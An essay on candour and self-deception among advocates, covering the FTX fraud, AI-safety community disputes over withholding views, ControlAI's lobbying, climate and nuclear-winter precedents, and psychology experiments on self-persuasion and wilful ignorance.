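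However, Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors and hoping for a lighter sentence, and her account made her own crimes easier to understand. A swindler with no interest in philosophy could also have taken deposits to cover trading losses, lied about it and then lied in court. Some of the spending was for Bankman-Fried's own benefit, and it is hard to believe that he carefully calculated the greater good before every purchase. A few days after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in private messages whether the ethics had been mostly a front. He agreed, then added that this was not all of it but a lot. In the same question, Piper had also asked whether people simply like winners and hate losers, so it isn't clear what he was agreeing to.

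Bankman-Fried may also have deceived himself about the risk. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry, notes that he still insists FTX was solvent, but uses his own definition of the word, which requires only that it had more assets than liabilities. An exchange can meet that test and still fail, because customers can ask for their money on any day and the assets may take months to sell. FTX's stake in Anthropic became very valuable after the bankruptcy and helped to repay customers. But they had never agreed to the bet, and its later success is little evidence that it was reasonable.

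Self-deception cannot explain the falsified records. Someone who sincerely believes that the money will come back still knows where it is today, and Bankman-Fried told customers it was somewhere else. Most plausibly, he knew he was lying about where the money was, he probably believed he could put it back, and a moral theory that rejected rules against lying and stealing made it easier for him to accept doing both. How much the theory contributed is uncertain, since many people have committed similar frauds without one.

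He harmed the cause he claimed to serve, though nobody can calculate how that affected extinction risk. Effective altruism lost much of its good reputation and its second-largest prospective source of money, behind Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky concluded that recruiting people into the movement was worth less than he had thought, if only because a man who had looked like one of its greatest successes had done so much harm.

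To follow a rule against lying to customers, Bankman-Fried would only have needed to know whether their deposits were where he said they were. He could have followed it without forecasting Alameda's profits, the chance of a run on the exchange or the good that his donations would do.

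## Withholding beliefs in order to stay persuasive

An advocate can leave people badly misinformed without lying. Someone who thinks advanced AI may well kill everyone, and who would halt its development immediately if they could, might recommend safety tests to a minister without saying anything false. The minister will probably conclude that the advocate considers safety tests roughly adequate.

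Advocates usually come to withhold their beliefs by steps that look reasonable. They guess what the audience is ready to hear. They worry that saying more would make them look like cranks, and that the minister would then ignore their modest proposals too. So they ask for what seems feasible and keep the rest to themselves. Campaigners use the term "Overton window" for the range of views an audience finds respectable, and a lot of lobbying advice amounts to staying inside it.

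People who keep quiet never find out how the audience would have reacted, so they rarely discover that they guessed wrong. Their silence also makes it harder for anyone else to speak. Suppose a hundred experts advise a government and sixty of them privately favour halting AI development. Five say so whatever happens. The other fifty-five will say so only once they see at least ten people doing it. The government hears only five experts call for a halt and treats them as a fringe. Each silent expert sees this and decides that silence was prudent. If five of the silent experts spoke up together, the count would reach ten and the remaining fifty would follow. The same private opinions can therefore produce either five public supporters or sixty. The economist Timur Kuran, who called the hiding of private views "preference falsification", used this kind of reasoning to explain why governments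 that look secure can fall suddenly.

### The accusation of October 2023

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who worked at the London AI company Conjecture, accused many people in the AI safety community of misleading the public in this way. Leahy and Alfour had been talking to politicians, investors and researchers about halting the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They wrote that too many of these people thought a halt would be best but infeasible, and so were "tactical" about what they said publicly while avoiding outright lies.

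Leahy and Alfour called this lying. By their definition, people lie whenever they hide their beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things", regardless of what they intend or how it feels. They claimed that many in the community believed, but had never said publicly, that in a saner world all progress towards AGI would already have stopped, and that without a stop there is more than a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies.

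Leahy and Alfour's main example was support for responsible scaling policies. They said people who privately wanted a halt praised these policies much more loudly than they mentioned a halt. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that had helped devise the policies, described its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. As a result, Leahy and Alfour wrote, people kept telling them that most of the community disagreed, and AI companies used the same argument against them.

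They conceded that someone who starts being honest in public will lose influence at first, so they proposed that many people do it at once. ARC and the funder Open Philanthropy would announce that AGI progress should stop, safety staff at the companies would repeat it, and company leaders who agreed would follow. This is the step from five speakers to ten in the example above. But the plan works only if the silent people agree with each other, and the essay's evidence for this was mostly the two men's own account of private conversations.

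### The replies

Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano, who ran ARC, as "the loudest silence". Christiano replied in a comment on the essay that he did not think he had ever hidden his views about the dangers of AI or the advantages of going more slowly. He wrote that he often pointed out that the risk would be lower if people could coordinate to build AI later. He usually added that this looked costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

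Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who disclosed that he was friendly with many of the groups the essay attacked, thought it misstated their beliefs. Many of them doubted that pausing the training of larger models would help much, because chips and algorithms would keep improving and companies could leap ahead when the pause ended. Pausing hardware as well might work, but it would mean asking firms like Nvidia to mostly shut down. Many also thought that other policies could bring the risk below 10 per cent. Greenblatt himself thought that well-made scaling policies enforced by a regulator could reduce it to under 5 per cent. Someone with these views who endorses scaling policies isn't hiding a wish for an immediate halt.

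This is the most damaging reply, because it removes the gap between private and public belief on which the accusation depends, though not for everyone. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in the same thread that he would "absolutely" press a magic button that stopped all AGI progress for 50 years. He still thought a generic government pause would be bad policy, and saw no great need for everyone to announce their view of the button. He compared this to climate change, where he thought scientists had helped by saying that the danger was real, but pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had done harm. Hubinger's position is consistent, but a politician who knew only that he supported scaling policies would be missing something important about him.

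Greenblatt did agree with part of the essay. He thought AI companies should state their views on the risk clearly, and that leaving out true things to stay respectable and gain power was "sketchy".

Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano at ARC, objected to the accusation of bad faith. He argued that if one side treats the other's words as calculated moves, the two can't work out together who is right. He thought such an accusation needed very strong evidence and that Leahy and Alfour had offered very little. Others disliked their vocabulary. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, a commenter said that most people would call the conduct it described misleading, or at worst a lie by omission. The commenter added that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, so long as they don't misrepresent their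 preference elsewhere.

Neyman also brought up ControlAI, an anonymous group that was campaigning against responsible scaling policies. It had hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square in London, showing a video of Christiano giving his estimates of the chance of catastrophe, with the slogan "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control" on the back. Neyman suspected a link with the essay and asked the essayists to disclose any they had. Peter Barnett then found that ControlAI's website now named Andrea Miotti as its director and listed his other job at Conjecture. The site had named nobody on 18 October, six days before the essay appeared on LessWrong. Campaigners can have good reasons for anonymity, such as avoiding unfair retaliation, and ControlAI had corrected the omission. But for a time readers could not know that a campaign attacking other people's lack of candour shared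 a senior figure with the essayists' company.

### The view from Washington

Eli Tyre, who had recently interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating grants, agreed with almost all of the essay's content but not its framing. He thought many people in the field said only things they believed, but left out beliefs that would sound too strange. His central example was someone who argues for AI regulation because AI could help terrorists make biological weapons. Most people making that argument do think the danger is real, he wrote, but he suspected that many of them were more worried about AI itself taking over.

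He would count it as a lie if someone, asked directly about a takeover, implied that the risk was lower than they believed. Habryka offered a possible case from a US Senate hearing. A senator had asked about apocalyptic risks from AI, and Jason Matheny, who then ran the think tank RAND, answered that he didn't know. Arthur Conmy defended Matheny, arguing that the question was mainly about timing. Ben Pace checked the recording and reported that the other two witnesses had played down apocalyptic risks before Matheny spoke. Pace thought Matheny had avoided the question but not actively misled anyone, and Conmy then largely agreed. They were all guessing at Matheny's private views, and he may really not have known.

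Later in 2023, Habryka discussed the essay in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* with OliviaJ, a former Conjecture employee who had moved to Washington to work on AI policy. She said she used to have "a very similar rant" but had grown more sympathetic to people working with government. She had heard second-hand of a congressional office that took someone less seriously after they mentioned existential risk, and other staffers had told her the subject would be poorly received. She said time was also a problem, because connecting an AI takeover to the policy on an official's desk takes many steps. She was often tempted to mention her main worry briefly and then talk about terrorists and foreign adversaries.

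She thought this misled officials about which dangers the speaker considered most important and how worried the speaker was. An advocate who lists catastrophe among the risks to balance against innovation can sound nothing like a person who believes that everyone might die. An official who hears this may put the word "catastrophic" in a press release without taking a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe seriously.

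Habryka sympathised with people who struggle to explain an unfamiliar idea, but objected to those who asked others to conceal their beliefs or connections for them. He had often heard that effective altruists in Washington recruited each other into important policy jobs, asked the recruits to keep quiet about how well they knew one another, and punished those who talked. He thought that after FTX the public had good reason to want to know about such relationships. He feared that officials who discovered a hidden network would try to destroy all of it, because they could not tell who belonged to it. OliviaJ settled on a more permissive rule for affiliations, which was that people need not volunteer them but should answer honestly when asked and never ask others to play them down.

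The two also disagreed about whether silence had worked. Habryka said that for about five years policy specialists had been the loudest in urging others not to discuss extinction in public, and that policy began to change only when people ignored them and published open letters in 2023. OliviaJ doubted that anyone could have spoken so openly before ChatGPT without the backlash the specialists feared. Habryka admitted that this was possible. ChatGPT appeared a few months before the letters, so the timing fits either account.

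Both also had complaints about Conjecture's own candour. OliviaJ said that it often left out information knowing that this would mislead, though she added that its leaders had given her plenty of room to raise her concerns. Habryka said that Alfour had pressed him to delete comments critical of OpenAI from LessWrong because they would damage relations with the company. Conjecture had given OliviaJ a somewhat different account. The request itself is not in doubt, and Habryka and Alfour later discussed it publicly in *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*. If Habryka is right about the reason, Alfour himself once put good relations with an AI company ahead of open criticism.

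### ControlAI and the British Parliament

From December 2024, ControlAI staff sent cold emails to British politicians, briefed those who replied on the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI, and asked them to sign a public statement. In early 2026 Alfour, who had devised the strategy, announced that the campaign had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and that 112 supported it. Policy experts had warned him that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. He wrote that they had been wrong, and blamed "the Spectre", his name for the AI safety community's tendency to keep finding respectable alternatives to telling people plainly about the danger. He attributed this tendency to fear, self-interest and close ties to AI companies. The alternatives he listed included technical safety jobs at AI companies and most think-tank work.

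One critic counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five of the MPs at random and found that one had given a speech about superintelligence, while the others had said nothing about AI or had talked about topics such as deepfakes and data centres. A parliamentary motion about the dangers of chatbots had attracted 33 MPs at about the same time, so a few dozen signatures against AI might not be hard to get. Alfour replied that he had wanted to show that the subject was never out of bounds, not to assess ControlAI's impact. That answers the critic's point about the signatures, but Alfour had also told other organisations that they were wasting their money and talent, and to support that claim he needed evidence that his approach worked better than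 theirs.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026), a co-written assessment that discloses its authors' close ties to the group, gives the most detailed figures. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who had not already backed it signed after a meeting. With roughly three staff working on Parliament, it gained about 94 supporters a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, a climate campaign with a similar structure. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, by Miotti, writing as Andrea (2026), gives a larger total of 279 lawmakers briefed by March, but this includes other countries.

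Politicians who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* commit to less than the campaign's supporters sometimes imply. They agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems. On extinction, the statement only reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company leaders have called the risk a priority. A politician could sign it without expecting extinction or wanting a ban.

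Some supporters have gone much further. Des Browne, a former defence secretary on ControlAI's list, argued publicly for an international prohibition on superintelligence (Browne, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence, though bills of this kind very rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). By July 2026 the former MP Luciana Berger, now in the House of Lords, was leading the campaign (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*).

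All this is good evidence against the prediction that politicians will refuse to listen, but much weaker evidence about whether frankness produces better laws than quiet lobbying. The politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably the most receptive, and nobody has compared them with a similar group who heard only about safety tests. The experts' advice might also have been sound in 2018, when few people outside the field had heard a scientist discuss the danger.

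The argument over Alfour's post also turned to ControlAI's earlier campaign for laws against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices made with AI. Habryka said that the campaign had exaggerated the problem with cherry-picked statistics. He also guessed that the organisers did not think deepfakes were especially bad and mainly wanted to slow AI down, but he offered no evidence about their motives. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He said that deepfakes make fraud and sexual abuse much easier, that almost anyone can become a victim, and that the arguments were on the campaign's website and in a longer report. If Habryka's guess were right, the organisers would have done what Alfour accuses others of doing, by campaigning on a lesser danger because the public would accept it more readily.

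### Climate change and nuclear winter

Climate scientists had argued about candour long before this. In 1988, after a summer of heat and drought put global warming on American front pages, the climatologist Stephen Schneider described a "double ethical bind" in an editorial for his colleagues (Schneider (1988), *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*). Scientists owe the public every caveat, but they also want to prevent harm, and a twenty-second television appearance leaves no time for them all. He also worried that scientists would lose credibility if they let people blame the heat on the greenhouse effect and the next summer was cold.

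He repeated the idea to *Discover* magazine in 1989, saying that scientists who want media coverage have to "offer up scary scenarios" and make "little mention of any doubts". He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

Opponents of climate policy quoted the passage for years, usually without its last sentence. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon attributed to Schneider the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon told the editor about the mistake, but the issue had already gone to press. Schneider (1996) replied that even Simon's corrected version distorted his meaning, because he had been complaining about soundbites, not recommending exaggeration. *No grey areas in a green's world*, in Times Higher Education, also states that Simon grossly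 misquoted Schneider, and reports Schneider's claim that he had meant the passage as a tongue-in-cheek caricature.

That last claim is hard to accept, since he had made much the same point seriously in the editorial a year earlier, where he wrote of "uneasy trade-offs" and looked for phrases that would not do "too much damage" to the complexity of the science. His critics misquoted him, but he did think some loss of accuracy was unavoidable. To limit this loss, he compared the weather to loaded dice. Greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones, so hot summers become more likely, but no single hot summer proves that anyone has changed the dice. This comparison takes only a few seconds to explain and keeps the uncertainty. He also published articles and books at increasing levels of detail, so that anyone who had heard the short version could look up the doubts.

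The dispute over nuclear winter concerned certainty too. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block sunlight and freeze much of the Earth. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) began by saying that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than others. He then wrote that the study "demonstrates" severe and prolonged cold, and drew the "apparently inescapable" conclusion that the superpowers must cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size. The group announced its findings publicly before the full paper appeared in *Science*, although almost a hundred scientists had already discussed them at a conference in April.

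George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom Sagan had thanked for discussing or reviewing his article, called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in 1986 that the subject had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity. Both remarks appear in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a blog hostile to the theory. Schneider himself, writing with Thompson in *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), argued that the cooling would probably be milder than first calculated, though still dangerous.

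Sagan's basic claim has held up better than his certainty about it. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that later studies weakened the most extreme predictions but still found that a major war would cause catastrophic cooling. He also notes that the theory's fiercest critics worked at American weapons laboratories, which stood to gain from a larger nuclear programme. Scientists still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to affect the climate. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) identifies fires and their emissions as one of the most uncertain parts of the problem.

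Nobody has shown that Sagan privately doubted what he wrote, so he may have been overconfident but honest. The temptation in Schneider's bind is also the opposite of the one in the AI dispute. Climate scientists on television were tempted to sound more certain than they were because drama brought coverage, while AI policy advisers meeting officials are tempted to sound less alarmed than they are because they lose access if they sound alarmed. In both cases the audience misjudges what the expert thinks.

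### Where emphasis becomes deception

Leahy and Alfour's definition of lying is too broad because it covers too many ordinary omissions. Daniel Filan pointed out in the replies to their essay that if he doesn't mention his weekly iron supplement in a brief conversation, people will predictably assume that he doesn't take one. Nobody would call him a liar for that. He cited the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners expect speakers to supply what is relevant to the purpose of a conversation. Speakers mislead by staying silent when they exploit that expectation.

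This suggests a narrower test, under which leaving something out is deceptive if the speaker expects the listener to end up with a false belief, knows that the truth might change the listener's decision, and leaves it out for that reason. Leaving out Filan's supplement is not deceptive, because it affects nobody's decision. The minimum-wage campaigner is not normally deceptive either, since politicians know that people ask for less than they want. Schneider's dice are not deceptive, because the listener ends up with a true belief, only a less detailed one. The test does not settle whether deception is ever justified. Habryka, for instance, accepts that dissidents under a dictatorship may hide their views and their friends.

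Tyre's biological weapons example is harder. An adviser might meet a Senate aide about a bill that would make companies test whether their models can help to build such weapons. She thinks the danger is real and the bill is good. But she works on AI mainly because she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it will escape human control, and she doesn't mention this. The aide wrongly concludes that biological weapons are her main concern and that the bill would deal with most of what worries her. The truth could easily change what he does, by making him want a broader bill or trust her less.

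Whether she deceived the aide therefore depends on why she kept quiet. If she had only fifteen minutes and left behind a paper setting out her wider views, she was choosing what to emphasise. If she kept quiet because she expected him to stop listening, she deceived him, even though every sentence she spoke was true. She may not know which it was, since a shortage of time is a convenient excuse. She can test this by imagining that the aide had offered her another half-hour. If she would still have avoided the subject, time was not the reason.

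She could have avoided the problem in a few seconds by telling the aide that she worries most about losing control of AI altogether, that she puts the chance of that at about one in five, and that this bill would do little about it. He could then have asked her more about that or gone back to biological weapons.

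## How persuading others leads people to deceive themselves

If an adviser talks to officials about biological weapons every week for five years because that is what they will listen to, she may come to think that biological weapons are the main danger. By then she is no longer hiding anything from them. She has misled herself, which a rule against lying would not have prevented.

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers thought changes like this one help people deceive others. He first suggested it in 1976, in the foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. He and his colleagues published research supporting the idea four decades later, according to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*.

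### Trivers's hypothesis

A liar has to keep two stories in mind, the one they believe and the one they are telling. The effort can slow them down or make them nervous, and a suspicious listener may notice. Someone who believes the false story avoids this effort. If the truth comes out, they can also say sincerely that they made a mistake, and people usually punish mistakes less than lies. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) cited these advantages in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* to argue that self-deception evolved because it makes people better at deceiving others. The tendency could have spread without anyone planning it, because people who believed their own exaggerations won more allies and mates.

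People can reach a convenient belief by choosing which evidence to look at, judging it unevenly or forgetting part of it. A charity director might stop reading about her programme once she has found a favourable study. She might search an unfavourable study for flaws she would overlook in a favourable one. Or she might read both studies carefully but remember only the favourable one a year later.

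Selective search can mislead even someone who understands everything she reads. Suppose each new study of a programme is as likely to be favourable as unfavourable. A director who reads nine studies has an even chance of finding that most are favourable. If she instead stops as soon as favourable studies outnumber unfavourable ones, and reads nine at most, that chance rises to about 75 per cent. Half the time she stops after the first study. A careful reader would know that a lead of one study means very little, but a director who remembers only that the evidence was positive on balance will usually be too optimistic.

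### Objections to the hypothesis

The traditional account of self-deception, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, treats it like ordinary deception, in which one person gets another to believe something that the first knows to be false. This is puzzling, because a self-deceiver would have to know the truth and believe the falsehood at the same time. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier told Scientific American that the whole concept is misleading, because no part of the mind deliberately fools another part that counts as the "self". Robert Kurzban made a similar complaint in a commentary published with the 2011 article. But people can avoid finding out the truth without knowing what it is. The charity director, for example, only needs to suspect that the next study will be unwelcome.

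Trivers's explanation also assumes that liars are likely to get caught. In experiments, people tell lies from truths only slightly better than chance. If listeners are that bad at detecting lies, believing one's own lies brings little advantage. Von Hippel and Trivers thought these experiments underestimated how well people detect lies, because they mostly involve strangers who have little at stake and cannot ask questions.

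In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) had people record true and false video messages about news events. The speakers expected listeners to find their true messages more believable, but listeners did not. When their task was to persuade, most speakers told the truth despite an incentive to lie. Sincerity may therefore help less than speakers think, but a speaker who overrates it still has a reason to want to believe what they are saying.

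Mercier also believes that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. Self-deception has a disadvantage that lying does not, because a liar still knows the truth and can act on it. This disadvantage is especially serious for people trying to prevent a catastrophe, since a project that doesn't work will not prevent one even if its director sincerely believes in it.

The direct evidence was also thin in 2011. Even a sympathetic commentary pointed out that most of the studies cited in the article examined what happens inside one person's mind, rather than testing whether self-deceivers are better at fooling other people.

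### Experiments on persuasion

Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, paid 306 online participants to write about a fictional man called Mark. Some had to make him seem likeable, some had to make him seem unlikeable, and the rest could convey whatever impression they formed. Before writing, they watched a series of short videos about him and could stop after any of them. For some participants, the series began with good behaviour, such as Mark returning a wallet, and his behaviour got steadily worse until he punched a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first.

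People paid to praise Mark stopped watching sooner if the flattering videos came first. They also ended up with a higher opinion of him, and other participants found their essays more convincing. People paid to criticise him showed the reverse pattern.

Trivers would predict this, but someone who needs material for a flattering essay might also stop watching once they have enough, to save time. It is also uncertain whether writers' final opinions of Mark affected their essays, because Smith and colleagues assigned the goals at random but could not assign the opinions. Watching mostly flattering videos might have improved both a writer's opinion and the essay, without the opinion affecting the essay.

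In two laboratory experiments published in 2019, Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele gave 688 people an intelligence test and told half of them that they could later earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated the chance that they had scored in the top half of their group of four, with a reward for accuracy. Those who expected to persuade others gave higher estimates, 62 per cent against 58 in the first experiment and 61 against 54 in the second. The overall difference was fairly small, about 0.3 standard deviations. The first result would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance without one unusually pessimistic participant, but the larger second experiment found the same effect.

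Bluffing is an unlikely explanation, since participants were paid for accuracy and no other participant would see their answers. The two economists also tested whether confidence helps people persuade. Before the interviews in the first experiment, they gave the persuaders feedback on their performance that was right only three times out of four, so some people became more confident by luck than others who had done equally well. Each extra percentage point of confidence raised the interviewers' estimates by about a third of a point. This is better evidence than the Mark experiment that believing something makes a person more persuasive.

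In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) looked more closely at how people search for information. They gave 600 Americans recruited online a 30-question general-knowledge test. Half of the participants then estimated their own scores, with a bonus for accuracy, before writing an essay to convince strangers that they had done well. The other half wrote the essay first. In one version of the experiment, participants could first pick ten questions and see whether they had got them right. Those about to write the essay had answered 80 per cent of their chosen questions correctly, compared with 67 per cent for those about to estimate their scores.

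The essay writers' choices were close to a fair sample of the test. Most of the gap between the two groups came from the other group, who checked harder questions, perhaps because they were unsure about those. So the prospect of persuading someone may have removed the urge to look for bad news without creating an urge to look for good news. But when Soldà and colleagues repeated this part with 100 students in a laboratory, the persuaders did pick questions that flattered them, by about 12 percentage points.

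Writing the essay first had a small effect on beliefs, raising people's estimates of their own scores by 0.65 of a question, or 0.11 standard deviations. Participants as a whole slightly underestimated their scores, so the extra confidence may have made some of them more accurate on this measure. But they greatly overestimated how they ranked against others, and the persuaders overestimated it more. The researchers had also predicted that letting people choose their own feedback would increase the effect, but found no clear sign of this.

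Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, concluded that people giving advice exaggerated their certainty on purpose, mainly to look competent, and had not deceived themselves. Across four experiments, advisers claimed more certainty than people making the same kind of judgement in private, and they kept doing so after the people they advised had penalised them for it. Van Zant judged whether the exaggeration was deliberate by comparing what advisers said with what they privately believed.

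These findings are compatible, because an advocate might deliberately exaggerate a lot in public while their private opinion moves a little in the same direction. But Van Zant's results are a reason not to assume that a person who sounds too sure must be sincere.

### Debaters with a randomly assigned side

People usually argue for what they already believe, which makes it hard to tell whether arguing changed their minds. Competitive debating avoids this problem, because organisers assign the sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. The debaters learned the subject and their side, prepared for 15 minutes, answered questions about the subject and then debated for an hour.

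One debate was about whether to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. The researchers asked debaters how likely it was that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. If true, this would help one side, and the debaters could win money for accuracy. Across 19 subjects, the two sides' beliefs about such facts differed by 7.2 percentage points after the 15 minutes of preparation. Their estimates of each side's chance of winning the debates in other rooms also differed, by 5.9 points. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation.

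Hearing the other side for an hour did not clearly reduce either difference, though the debaters learned new arguments from their opponents. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect either. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias about facts, but just as much about which side would win. The judges, who came from the same debating community, predicted the bias fairly well. At the two online competitions, about 80 per cent of the bias about facts that remained after the debates was still there the next day.

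It is less certain whether the debaters would act on their new beliefs. When they divided a small sum between a neutral charity and one connected with the debate's subject, their assigned side had no clear effect on the split before the debate and only a slight effect afterwards.

Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the same data in several ways, and the main results held. They also found that debaters arguing for a motion had moved 9.3 points from their starting beliefs, while those arguing against showed no statistically significant shift. Schwardmann and colleagues had compared both sides with the judges, who had no side to defend, and found that both had moved equally. The disagreement is unresolved. It has little bearing on whether the bias exists, but if Brunetti and colleagues are right, advocates have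 more reason to worry about it, because they mostly argue in favour of things.

The debaters' average shift was about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that researchers may have picked subjects likely to produce a big effect, or that journals may have preferred striking results. They knew of an exact replication of only one of those earlier studies. In that study, pairs of people negotiated over a fictitious lawsuit. Those who learned which side they were on before reading the case file disagreed more about a fair settlement than those who learned it afterwards. The replication found an effect about half as large as the original.

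The evidence for an older explanation of self-persuasion is weaker. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people who freely agree to argue against their own opinion feel uncomfortable about the contradiction and change their opinion to remove it. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses the largest attempt to repeat the standard experiment, in which people at many laboratories wrote essays. Contrary to the theory's prediction, having a free choice about whether to write the essay made no difference. But people who wrote against their own opinion did shift towards the essay's position, compared with people who wrote about something neutral. Arguing a case does seem to change minds, then, but discomfort may not be the reason. Schwardmann and colleagues' simpler explanation for part of the effect is that people think of more arguments for their own side and forget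 to allow for having looked harder there.

### From a weekend of debating to a career

The bias is probably larger in professional advocates than in debaters. Debaters switch sides between rounds, so the effects can cancel out, while an advocate argues the same side for years. Advocates may also lose income and friends if they change their minds, and colleagues who share their beliefs are unlikely to correct them. The head of an AI company has to persuade investors and recruits that the company should exist, and so has a strong motive to believe it.

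Other differences point the opposite way. Advocates have time to read the opposing case properly and may see predictions fail. Most also chose their cause because they already found it convincing. Much of their certainty therefore did not come from trying to persuade others, and the experiments measure only the part that did.

Nobody has followed people assigned at random to years of advocacy, so we don't know whether the small shifts in belief add up or level off. The closest long-term evidence is about self-interest. Squatters in Argentina who gained legal title to their land, largely by chance, became more favourable to free markets than neighbours without title. In another study, managers remembered their past performance reviews as better than they had been and stayed overconfident. Both findings suggest that convenient beliefs can last outside the laboratory. But owning land also gives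 people new experiences, and some of the squatters may have learned something true about markets.

Persuading others for a living probably makes people somewhat too sure of their message, but it is unlikely to explain how someone comes to believe something they had good reason to reject. A 7-point shift could raise an estimate of a project's chance of success from 50 to 57 per cent, which might be enough to win a close funding decision but would not make a hopeless project look good.

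### Status for good intentions

People can also mislead themselves when they aren't trying to persuade anyone of a particular claim. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, argues in *Managing risks while trying to do good* that even sincere altruists want status as well as results, and that communities usually award status for trying to do good, before anyone knows the consequences. Dai thinks this is partly unavoidable, because people need encouragement while they work and influence to get anything done, and a community cannot wait twenty years for results before awarding status.

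If a project might do serious harm, someone who cared only about results would want to know about the danger. But someone who also wants admiration has a reason to play it down, because admitting it would mean admitting that the project does less good, on average, than people think. Dai suggests that such people may hide the risk from themselves as well as from others. Unlike Trivers's explanation, this one doesn't require the person to have a lie to tell, only to enjoy being seen as someone who helps.

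Suppose two people are starting similar organisations to train new AI safety researchers, and each organisation has, say, a one in five chance of mainly supplying staff to companies that make AI more dangerous. One founder tells donors about this risk, and the other has never thought about it. The second founder sounds more impressive and probably gets the money and the conference invitations, so the community rewards the founder who knew less, even though nobody lied. If the harm appears five years later, few people will connect it with what either founder said at the start.

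A reply to Dai's post describes the same incentive from experience. The writer and others had asked publicly for criticism of their own projects and mostly regretted it. So few people do this that readers took the request as a sign that the project was unusually risky, when it really showed that someone had checked. Dai had run into a related problem while drafting the post, and deleted an example of someone avoiding a question about risk, partly to avoid damaging a relationship with that person.

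There is some evidence that confidence brings status. The psychologist Cameron Anderson found in 2012 that people see the overconfident as more competent and give them higher standing. A two-year study of 894 Australian schoolboys found that those who overrated their sporting ability later became more popular, but those who overrated their intelligence did not. Neither study was about charities or extinction, and Dai gives no worked cases. The AI safety community also admires people who warn about risks, but usually risks that other people create. Admitting that one's own organisation might make things worse is much less rewarding, so this admiration may not count against Dai's argument.

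### Wilful ignorance

Dai's second founder had never thought about the risk. If she suspected it and chose not to look, this was wilful ignorance, which psychologists and economists have studied. In the usual experiment, a participant chooses between two payments, one slightly larger than the other. The larger one may leave a stranger worse off, and the participant can find out for free by pressing a button. Many people take the larger payment without pressing it.

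Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments in a 2023 meta-analysis. People were less generous when they could remain ignorant of the consequences than when the experimenters told them. Those who chose to find out were also more generous than those who were told without being given a choice. This suggests that less generous people tended to avoid the information, as they would if they wanted an excuse. Some of those who stayed ignorant were probably not paying attention.

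When small payments to strangers are at stake, it is well established that people avoid information to keep an excuse for acting selfishly. A research director who never asks what became of a failed project is in a similar position, because the answer might oblige her to close it. But finding out usually takes time or effort, and she can always say truthfully that she had something more urgent to do. People can also avoid information for reasons that have little to do with excuses. Some people at risk of serious disease refuse a test because they fear the result, and someone who thinks about human extinction all day may avoid bad news for the same reason.

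### Moral licensing

A person who gave up a well-paid job to work on extinction risk might feel entitled to bend a rule. In an early experiment on moral licensing, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave some people a chance to reject blatantly sexist statements, and those people were later more willing to say that a man was better suited to a stereotypically male job. They seemed to worry less about appearing sexist after they had shown that they were not.

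The evidence has weakened since then. Irene Blanken and colleagues found a modest effect in a 2015 meta-analysis, but it was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, a common sign that null results are missing. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalysed the data in 2019 with methods that correct for this and got much smaller estimates, some close to zero.

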